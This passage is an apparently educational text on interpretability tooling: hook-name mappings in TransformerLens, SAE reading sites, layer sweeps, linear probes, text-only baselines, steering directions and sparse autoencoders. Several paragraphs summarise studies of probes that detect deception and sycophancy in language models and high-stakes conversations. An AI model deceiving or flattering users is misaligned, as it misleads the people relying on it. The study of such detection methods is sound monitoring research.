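Much published code uses different names for the same sites. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that earlier versions of the library reimplemented every model in one common design, HookedTransformer. This made new models slow to add, and any difference from the original could be a bug. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead attaches hooks to the Hugging Face Transformers implementation through a wrapper called TransformerBridge.

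| Site | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| resid_pre | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
| resid_mid | `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` | `blocks.5.ln2.hook_in` |
| resid_post | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| attn_out | `blocks.5.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` |
| mlp_out | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` |
| z | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` |

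The documentation is inconsistent about some of these. In May 2026, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* listed `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both resid_mid and attn_out, which can't be the same vector unless resid_pre is zero. As of June 2026, the class reference maps resid_mid to `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the normalisation before the MLP, and attn_out to `attn.hook_out`. The class reference is almost certainly right, because TransformerLens describes `attn.hook_out` as firing on the attention module's output before the block adds it to the stream. The second identity test shows which mapping is correct for any particular model and version.

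The structure page also links the old name `hook_result` to an array of shape [batch, position, d_model]. In the older library, `result` had a separate vector for each head, so code that expects to select head 3 may receive the sum over all heads instead. In this case, the mismatch is visible in the array's shape, which has no head axis.

TransformerLens's documentation is also inconsistent about when the old names work. The migration guide says they work without any changes, but the page on hooks says they are available only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. That call can change the activations themselves, as explained below, so the new names are safer. Larson expects the old names to last through all 3.x versions but lists their removal as a candidate for 4.0.

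### Models with a different block

The identities assume that attention writes to the stream before the MLP reads it. In some models, both sublayers read resid_pre and the block adds their outputs together:

```
resid_post = resid_pre + attn_out + mlp_out
```

These parallel models have no resid_mid, because the stream never contains the attention output without the MLP output. TransformerLens lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon as parallel, so the Pythia models in Lawson and colleagues' study of neighbouring layers have no resid_mid. If a paper reports results at resid_mid in a parallel model, the name must refer to something else.

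Gemma 3 is sequential, but it normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so the identity test must use the normalised output. Suppose resid_pre is (1, 0, 2, 0) and the attention module returns (0, 3, 0, 4). That output has length 5, so RMSNorm (leaving out its learned weights) multiplies it by √4 / 5 = 0.4 and gives (0, 1.2, 0, 1.6). The resid_mid is then (1, 1.2, 2, 1.6). Adding the raw output would give (1, 3, 2, 4), and the test would fail even though the site names are correct.

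In TransformerLens, a model's adapter can redirect the old name `hook_attn_out` from `attn.hook_out` to `ln1_post.hook_out`, which is after the extra normalisation. `hook_attn_out` and `attn.hook_out` can then return different vectors. Old and new names can also return different results in models that use AltUp, which keeps several versions of the stream side by side. In these models, `hook_in` returns the whole stack of versions, while `hook_resid_pre` returns only the active one.

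### Where Gemma Scope 2 reads its vectors

Some SAEs use another version of attn_out. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at three sites in every block. The residual SAEs read the stream after the MLP, which is the usual resid_post. The MLP SAEs read the MLP's output after the extra normalisation. The attention SAEs read the heads' outputs, joined end to end, before W_O and the normalisation.

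Three different vectors in Gemma 3 4B could therefore go by the name attn_out:

| Vector | Length | Hook on the bridge | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads joined together, before W_O | 8 × 256 = 2,048 | `attn.o.hook_in` | Gemma Scope 2's "attn_out" SAEs |
| After W_O, before normalisation | 2,560 | `attn.hook_out` | The library's default attn_out |
| After W_O and normalisation | 2,560 | `ln1_post.hook_out` | The vector that the block adds to the stream |

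Passing the usual attn_out to one of Gemma Scope 2's attention SAEs raises an error, because attn_out has 2,560 entries and the SAE takes 2,048. The same mistake would raise no error in GPT-2, whose 12 heads of 64 dimensions give 768 entries when joined, the same as its d_model.

The MLP SAEs lack this protection because the raw and normalised outputs of Gemma's MLP both have 2,560 entries. An SAE will run on either, but the raw output has a different scale, so using it would give meaningless results.

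Reading activations before W_O lets researchers see which heads an SAE feature draws on, because each head still has its own 256 entries. After W_O, the heads' contributions are already added together. However, a direction in the space before W_O is not a direction in the residual stream. To compare it with a residual stream direction, researchers first have to multiply it by W_O and, in Gemma 3, also account for the normalisation.

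### Hidden states in Hugging Face

Many researchers skip TransformerLens and ask Hugging Face's own library for the model's `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes this as a list with the output of the embeddings, if the model has an embedding layer, followed by one entry for each layer. For Gemma 3 4B that makes 35 entries for 34 blocks, and the index shifts by one:

| Entry | Usual name |
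|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | resid_pre of block 0 |
| `hidden_states[1]` | resid_post of block 0 |
| `hidden_states[17]` | resid_post of block 16 |
| `hidden_states[18]` | resid_post of block 17 |

To reproduce the complaint result, a researcher needs `hidden_states[18]`, which holds the vectors from layer 17. Entry 17 holds the vectors from layer 16. If a researcher ran the layer 17 SAE on those instead, the features might look plausible, because the shapes match and the vectors are probably similar. But Lawson and colleagues' results showed that similar vectors don't guarantee the same features.

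The last entry may not be the resid_post of the last block. Hugging Face warns that some models apply normalisation or other processing to the final hidden state before returning it, but doesn't list which models do. To check for normalisation, the researcher can multiply the last entry directly by the unembedding matrix. If the result is exactly the model's logits, the model has already applied the final normalisation. This test needs adjusting for models that process the logits afterwards. To get the vector before normalisation, the researcher has to attach a hook to the last block.

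A normalised last entry can distort a comparison between layers. In a plot of vector length by depth, for example, it could look like a sudden drop caused by the last block.

### Weight processing

Two versions of the software can return different activations for the same model, block and site. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, HookedTransformer altered the weights by default when it loaded a model, while TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The alterations change some activations but not the model's output probabilities.

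One change, centring, makes the entries of every vector that a sublayer writes to the stream average 0. It works for models with LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm that subtracts a vector's average before rescaling it. Centring doesn't affect later computation because LayerNorm would remove the average anyway. For example, (2, 0, 1, 3) has an average of 1.5, so centring turns it into (0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5), and LayerNorm gives the same result for both.

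Subtracting the average from an activation vector (centring it) can change a classifier's prediction even when the model behaves identically. Suppose a classifier takes the vector's dot product with (0, 0, 1, 1) and predicts "complaint" if the result is above 2. The original vector scores 4 and the centred one scores 1, so the prediction changes. Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average, so centring would also change what an RMSNorm model computes.

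The other default changes mostly affect other sites. Folding a normalisation's learned weights into the next matrix changes the cached output of that normalisation. Centring the unembedding shifts all the logits at a token position by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Compatibility mode also folds the attention value biases into the output bias, which changes z but not attn_out.

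A probe or SAE should receive vectors processed the same way as its training data. To know exactly which vector an older GPT-2 result used, a reader needs the library version and loading options as well as the label "block 5 resid_post".

### Choosing the layer by a sweep

The choice of layer depends partly on the research question. Researchers need many layers to study how a representation develops, but one good layer is enough to detect complaints. They usually find that layer with a layer sweep, repeating the same measurement at every layer and comparing the results.

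In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. A linear probe scores a vector by a weighted sum of its entries, and they averaged over the tokens of each conversation.

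They compared the layers using five-fold cross-validation. This method splits the training data into five parts, trains on four and measures accuracy on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been used once for testing. Average accuracy rose until layer 30, about 38% of the way through the model, and then declined slowly.

They still used layer 31 in their main experiments because it had performed best in an earlier cross-validation run. The difference is unlikely to matter much, since the decline after the peak is so slow. But the best layer differed between two runs by the same researchers, which shows that a sweep may identify it only roughly.

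The paper's description of the site is also ambiguous. McKenzie and colleagues read the residual stream "before the layer norm" of layer 31, but a Llama block has two normalisations, one before attention and one before the MLP. The phrase could therefore mean resid_pre of block 31, which is the same vector as resid_post of block 30, or it could mean resid_mid of block 31. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result exactly would have to check the code.

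### Selecting on validation data

A sweep tests many options, so some will do well by luck. Suppose that probes at all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B have a true accuracy of 80%, and that a researcher tests each on the same 200 emails. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring probe would reach about 86% on average, although it is no better than the others. In practice, probes at neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller. Trying several sites in each layer would increase it.

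The researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its accuracy on another. With 1,000 labelled emails, the researcher might train a probe for each layer on 600, pick the layer that does best on a validation set of 200, and test only that layer on the remaining 200. Cross-validation does the same without setting aside a fixed part of the training data.

McKenzie and colleagues followed this rule. They chose the layer on their training data and tested the probes on six other datasets. This protects their test results from the kind of luck described above, but it doesn't guarantee that they found the best layer for those datasets. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while most of the test data came from people, and a different layer might suit real conversations better. The published curve is also for a probe that averages over tokens. Most of the later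 experiments used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, which may have a different best layer.

A peak in accuracy at layer 30 also doesn't mean that the model computes the seriousness of a conversation there, since earlier blocks may have written the information. Researchers would look at attn_out and mlp_out in the layers where accuracy rises to find out which sublayers wrote it. Accuracy at every layer is more informative than accuracy at the best layer alone, because it shows whether the result depends on a narrow choice of layer.

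### Fixed depths

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so their developers often choose the layers in advance. Gemma Scope 2, for example, offers its widest range of dictionaries at four layers (9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model). A layer's percentage depth is its number divided by the number of blocks, which puts layer 17 of this 34-block model at 50%. But layer numbers start at 0, so the vector at layer 17 resid_post has already passed through 18 blocks, or 53%.

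McDougall and colleagues describe the four layers as fixed percentiles of the model's depth, which are the same for every model size. The layers are reasonably spread out, but nobody chose them for how easily complaints, or any other concept, can be read there. A paper may report on layer 17 simply because a suitable SAE existed for it. The best layer could also fall between two of the four. The peak in McKenzie and colleagues' sweep, at 38% of the model's depth, would lie between the first two, at 25% and 50%.

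Gemma Scope 2 also has SAEs for every layer, but with fewer options. The 64k dictionary in the invented result exists only at the four selected layers, so a researcher sweeping all 34 layers would have to switch to 16k or 256k. The dictionary size should stay the same throughout the sweep, because otherwise a difference between layers could come from the change in size.

Layer numbers are easy to mix up. The sample code on Google's download page for the 4B model loads an SAE for layer 12 from the folder with the four selected layers, but layer 12 isn't one of them. It is one of the four for the 270M model, which the page also mentions by mistake, so the example was probably copied from that model's page.

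Percentage depth is better than layer number for comparing positions across models. Layer 31 is 39% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B but 50% of the way through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 blocks. Two models may still have done different processing by the same percentage depth.

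## Measuring a concept with a direction or a linear probe

After choosing a layer and site, a researcher has one activation vector per token. The simplest way to measure a concept in such a vector x is to pick a direction w, a vector with the same number of entries, and compute the dot product w · x as a score. The score is high when x has a large component along w, and changes to x at right angles to w don't affect it.

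To find a useful w, researchers start with labelled examples, such as vectors from complaints and from other emails. In this section, each email has one vector, taken at its last token.

### Two recipes and an example

The first recipe subtracts one average from another:

```
w = μ₁ − μ₀
```

Here μ₁ is the mean of the complaint vectors and μ₀ is the mean of the others. This direction, the difference of means, needs no training.

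The second recipe is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

```
p(complaint) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))
```

Training adjusts w and the offset b to maximize the probability of the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The trained classifier is a linear probe, like those in McKenzie and colleagues' layer sweep.

Suppose we have four emails and each email's vector has two entries. The vectors for the complaints average (4, 1) and those for the other emails average (2, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 1).

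| Email | Vector | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint A | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Complaint B | (6, 1) | 13 | 1 |
| Other C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Other D | (4, 0) | 8 | 0 |

The difference of means ranks D, which isn't a complaint, above complaint A. It gives the first entry twice the weight of the second because the class averages differ more in the first. But the first entry also varies a lot within both classes, perhaps because it reflects the length of the email.

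Logistic regression with a light penalty gives a direction close to (0, 1), since the second entry alone separates the classes. With w = (0, 4) and b = −2, for example, both complaints get a probability of 0.88 and both other emails get 0.12. A heavy penalty would move the direction back towards (2, 1).

Real vectors have far more entries, which makes overfitting easy. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 entries, so a linear classifier trained on 600 emails can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only scores on emails outside the training set are informative.

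### The linear representation hypothesis

Both recipes look for a single direction that represents a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because it allows some features not to be linear directions.

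The best-known counterexample comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. No single direction can put them in order. For instance, Monday and Wednesday get the same score along the direction that points at Tuesday. Engels and colleagues note that the circle is still linear in a looser sense, since it lies in a flat, two-dimensional subspace.

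A probe for one day can work well on such a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday scores 1 along its own direction and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. A good probe for Tuesday therefore doesn't show that the day of the week is represented by a single direction.

It is also unclear whether the points between the days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that placed an event at a certain hour on a certain day. The hour moved the day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the vector along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

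Lee and colleagues propose a falsifiable version of the hypothesis, in which a researcher specifies the model, site, feature and dataset, then claims that some linear readout gets the error below a stated level. If no linear readout does, the claim is false for that combination. The case against the claim is stronger if a nonlinear classifier succeeds on the same vectors, because the information is then present in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

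A failed probe can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, but probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

### AUROC and false alarms

AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive scores higher, counting a tie as half. In the table, the difference of means gives the complaints scores of 5 and 13 and the other emails scores of 0 and 8. The complaint scores higher in three of the four pairs, all except 5 and 8, so the AUROC is 0.75. With the direction (0, 1), the complaint scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

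AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing recipes whose scores have different scales. But anyone who uses a probe to flag emails also has to set a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the positives are. Suppose a detector with the invented study's AUROC of 0.91 runs on 10,000 emails, of which 100 are complaints. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches 80 of the complaints also flags about 14.6% of the other emails, or roughly 1,450, so only about one flagged email in 19 is a complaint. If 5,000 of the emails were complaints, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but the same threshold would catch 4,000 complaints with about 730 false alarms, and about 85% of the flags would be correct.

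### What a good score shows

A high AUROC on new emails shows that a weighted sum of the activations at this site can recover the labels, at least for emails like those in the test. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues treat that as a separate claim, which researchers have to test by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

The probe may also be detecting something other than the concept it is named after. If the complaints in the dataset are longer than the other emails, mostly concern deliveries, or arrive through a web form with a fixed header, the probe can score well by detecting length, topic or format.

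*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives a useful set of comparisons for a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts, without activations | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The shuffled-label result is close to chance, which suggests that the test answers didn't leak into training. But word counts alone account for about 45 of the probe's 54 points above chance, so only the remaining 9 points are evidence that layer 11 adds information beyond word counts.

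### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels destroys every link between text and label, so it can't show whether a probe relies on a misleading link. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a more demanding comparison for probes that label individual words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

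*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

Researchers can also design a control to test a specific alternative explanation. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe might predict success just by detecting a hidden state's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't explain their whole score.

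### Text-only baselines

The word-count classifier in the emotion table is a text-only baseline. A common version counts the words in each text, uses TF-IDF to give rare words more weight, and feeds the results to logistic regression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both such a baseline and always guessing the most common class.

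How much a probe outperforms TF-IDF depends heavily on the concept and the dataset. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 12B beat TF-IDF by only 0.01–0.03 AUROC. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 for a probe against 0.83 for TF-IDF, and attributes the gap to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning TF-IDF loses by counting each word separately.

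If a probe beats word counts by only a small margin, it may be detecting keywords or something better, and the dataset can't show which. A large margin doesn't necessarily reflect anything special about the model under study either. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, classified sentences from company reports and news by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Their best probes, which combined nearly all of a model's layers, reached AUROCs of 0.985, 0.976 and 0.913, compared with 0.954, 0.943 and 0.894 for TF-IDF, a method based on word counts. But a separate model built to turn texts into vectors did about as well as the probes, scoring 0.981, 0.977 and 0.918.

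### Balanced confounds and new sources

A better dataset can remove a shortcut in advance. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, pairs safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models. It kept each matched group of prompts together in either the training set or the test set, so that the test used words the probe had not seen in training. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC.

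On prompts from two other collections, the margin fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29–42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Balancing the words within XSTest had not removed every confound, and only a test set from another source revealed this.

The drop can be much larger. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two training examples in each pair had the same reply and differed only in the preceding instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probes used activations from the reply alone, so their input excluded the vectors on the words that revealed the label.

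Three of the five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on held-out examples of the same kind, where the honest and deceptive replies were identical. On two new datasets combined, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.722. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the first new dataset, where the honest and deceptive replies were also identical, but none scored above 0.706 on the second, where the replies differed. Testing on only the first new dataset would have made four of the probes look like nearly perfect deception detectors.

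### Cosine similarity and the shared mean

Researchers also compare activation vectors by cosine similarity, which requires no labels. As with neighbouring layers, a large component shared by all the vectors pushes every cosine towards 1, so the raw values can be misleading.

Suppose the mean vector at some site is (10, 0, 0), and two texts have the vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, −3, 0). They differ from the mean in opposite directions, yet their cosine similarity is 91/109, or about 0.83. After subtracting the mean from both, it is −1. A raw cosine similarity of 0.9 between two complaints is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for unrelated emails.

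The difference of means avoids the problem because the shared component cancels in the subtraction. The shared component doesn't change a probe's AUROC, since it adds the same amount to every score.

The mean you subtract determines what the comparison leaves out. Gupta and colleagues put each day of the week into the same sentence and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. This removed the effect of the sentence and left the differences between days.

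### Do the best probes also steer best?

A direction can also serve to steer a model, meaning that researchers add it to the activations during a run to push the output towards the concept. It is tempting to use the best probe for this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They compared a whole range of directions:

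```
w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)
```

The matrix Σ, the within-class covariance, describes how widely the vectors spread within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions with a wide spread. When λ is very large, it gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. In the four-email example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (2, 9). This direction corrects the ranking, scoring the complaints 13 and 21 and the other emails 0 and 8.

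A stronger push also disrupts the model more. To keep the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe and the best steering direction were different. Probing worked best when λ was roughly the average within-class variance per entry, where AUROCs were 0.96–0.98. AUROCs fell to 0.60–0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was about 10 to 316 times that variance, much closer to the difference of means. Repeating the experiment at ten depths gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 cases.

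The four emails suggest why. Adding (2, 1) to the vectors of the two ordinary emails turns them into exactly the vectors of the two complaints. Adding (0, 1) is enough to make the probe classify the ordinary emails as complaints, but it leaves the first entry unchanged. If later blocks respond to that entry, adding (0, 1) will have less effect than adding (2, 1).

How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best one for probing had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the probe and the steering used the same texts, but the best direction for probing still differed from the best one for steering. The evidence for this difference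 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using any particular intermediate direction.

Cosine similarity also predicted the effects of steering poorly. Sadeghi and Becker translated Qwen's difference-of-means direction for "unknown", which pushes a model to say that it doesn't know, into Gemma's activation space. The translated direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own, yet it raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 7 percentage points on questions where Gemma had been wrong and unsure. Gemma's own direction raised it by 18 points and a random direction by 1.

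These results concern directions from the formula, not trained logistic probes. Bajwa and Poesio tested trained probes and found the same split for two of three behaviours. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes conversations best on new data, while the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, but they never tried steering with the difference-of-means direction that had detected it best. They measured steering mainly by whether it changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. In most tests on new data, steering barely changed the replies the model wrote.

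## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector into features

A probe finds a direction for a concept that a researcher has already chosen and labelled. To find out what else an activation vector contains, researchers need a way to split it into parts that doesn't depend on labels chosen in advance. Individual neurons don't work well as these parts, because in language models a neuron rarely matches one recognisable concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, if a neuron activated on refund requests, French place names and closing brackets, its value alone would not show which of these the text contained.

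### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network compresses more concepts than it has dimensions into the same space, by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so at most 2,560 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another. Far more can be almost at right angles, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

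Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy model, a small network that compresses five input numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all five. The reconstruction ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the inputs were rarely zero, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

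If five directions point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. When one concept is active with a value of 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones.

This filter can fail when two concepts are active. Suppose their directions are at 0 and 144 degrees. Each active concept scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive concept between them, at 72 degrees, scores 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The compression therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

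*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important inputs and describes an intermediate case in which the network represents more inputs than it has dimensions but still drops some. If language models behave similarly, some concepts may be missing from an activation vector, and no method of splitting the vector could recover them.

It is less clear how well the superposition hypothesis describes real networks. Elhage and colleagues say that it is "very unclear what to generalize" from their toy models. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence of superposition in the early layers of a language model, based on probes that use only a few neurons. But polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence of superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that they can also result from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparsity,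 and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that neurons may be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

### The two equations

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the compression. It assumes that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns that dictionary from examples:

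```
f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂(f) = W_dec f + b_dec
```

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of x with one direction per feature, adds a bias, and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder. It rebuilds x by multiplying each active feature's vector by that feature's activation, summing the results, and adding a bias b_dec that is the same for every input.

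For Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, x has 2,560 entries. In a 64k-wide SAE, f has 65,536 entries, and the two matrices hold about 336 million weights. At a width of about a million, the matrices hold 5.4 billion weights, more than the 3.9 billion in the language model itself.

In some published equations, the encoder first subtracts b_dec from x. McDougall and colleagues did this while training the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, then folded the subtraction into b_enc, so the released SAEs follow the two lines above.

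Training minimises a loss with two parts:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)
```

The squared error measures how much of x the reconstruction misses. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, which is larger when more features are active, and λ sets its weight.

### A worked example

In this example, the activation vector is x = (3, 1), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), used for both encoding and decoding. The encoder biases are −0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the decoder bias is 0.

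The three dot products are 3, 1 and 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 = 2.6. Adding the biases gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which are called pre-activations because σ has not yet been applied. Three common choices of σ are ReLU, which keeps every positive value; TopK, which keeps the k largest; and JumpReLU, which keeps values above a threshold.

| Activation function | Activations | Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error |
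|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 3 | (2.56, 0.58) | 0.37 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | (2.5, 0, 0) | 1 | (2.5, 0) | 1.25 |

Using fewer features makes the description simpler but the reconstruction worse. Dropping the third feature adds only 0.13 to the error, while dropping the second adds another 0.75. If the penalty is λ for each active feature, the losses with three, two and one features are 0.37 + 3λ, 0.50 + 2λ and 1.25 + λ. Using two features gives the lowest loss when λ is between 0.13 and 0.75.

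The table doesn't rank the activation functions, because each row uses a different number of features. Every row also has an avoidable error. The vector (3, 1) is exactly 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), so activations of 3 and 1 would have rebuilt it perfectly, but the biases lowered both values by 0.5.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early studies of SAEs on language models, used an L1 penalty. With ReLU, this penalty is the sum of the feature activations. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

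L1 also penalises large activations, which makes them smaller than they should be. If a single feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and its activation f should be 3, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation shrinks to 2.5, as in the example.

Bias causes a similar problem. Without biases, ReLU would give the activations 3, 1 and 2.6, because x also points partly along the third direction. The reconstruction would be (4.56, 3.08), with a squared error of 6.76. A negative bias can keep the unwanted feature at zero, but it also reduces that feature's activation when the feature should be active. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) argue in *Jumping Ahead* that a ReLU encoder has to trade off false activations against activations that are too small.

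Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Developers usually prevent this by fixing each decoder vector's length at 1. This also makes activations easier to compare, since an activation of 10 on a decoder vector of length 0.5 adds only as much to the reconstruction as an activation of 5 on one of length 1.

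### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k largest pre-activations. They trained their SAEs on squared error alone, which removes the pressure to shrink activations. Choosing k also sets the number of active features directly, so the researcher doesn't have to search for the right λ. On GPT-2, TopK gave lower error than ReLU at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with SAE width.

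But TopK keeps the same number of features, k, for every token, however much information the token's vector contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule so that k is only an average over a batch. Suppose k = 2 and a batch has two tokens, with pre-activations (2.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (3, 2, 1.5). TopK keeps the two largest values for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, so the first token gets one feature and the second gets three.

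In one SAE, some tokens activated a single feature and others more than 80. The start token usually activated very few, which makes sense because its vector carries little information about the text.

If BatchTopK were still used after training, an email's features could change with the other emails in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold (JumpReLU) once training ends. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this approach. This is why an SAE's documentation may mention BatchTopK training while its settings file lists JumpReLU.

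### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In the worked example, setting the biases to zero and the thresholds to 0.6, 0.6 and 2.8 turns the pre-activations (3, 1, 2.6) into (3, 1, 0). The two features still active then rebuild (3, 1) exactly.

The thresholds are hard to train because a small change in one usually has no effect on the loss for a given vector. No pre-activation lies exactly on the threshold, so the slope is zero. But the average loss over many vectors does change, because a few pre-activations lie close enough for the threshold to cross them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. This also lets them penalise the number of active features directly.

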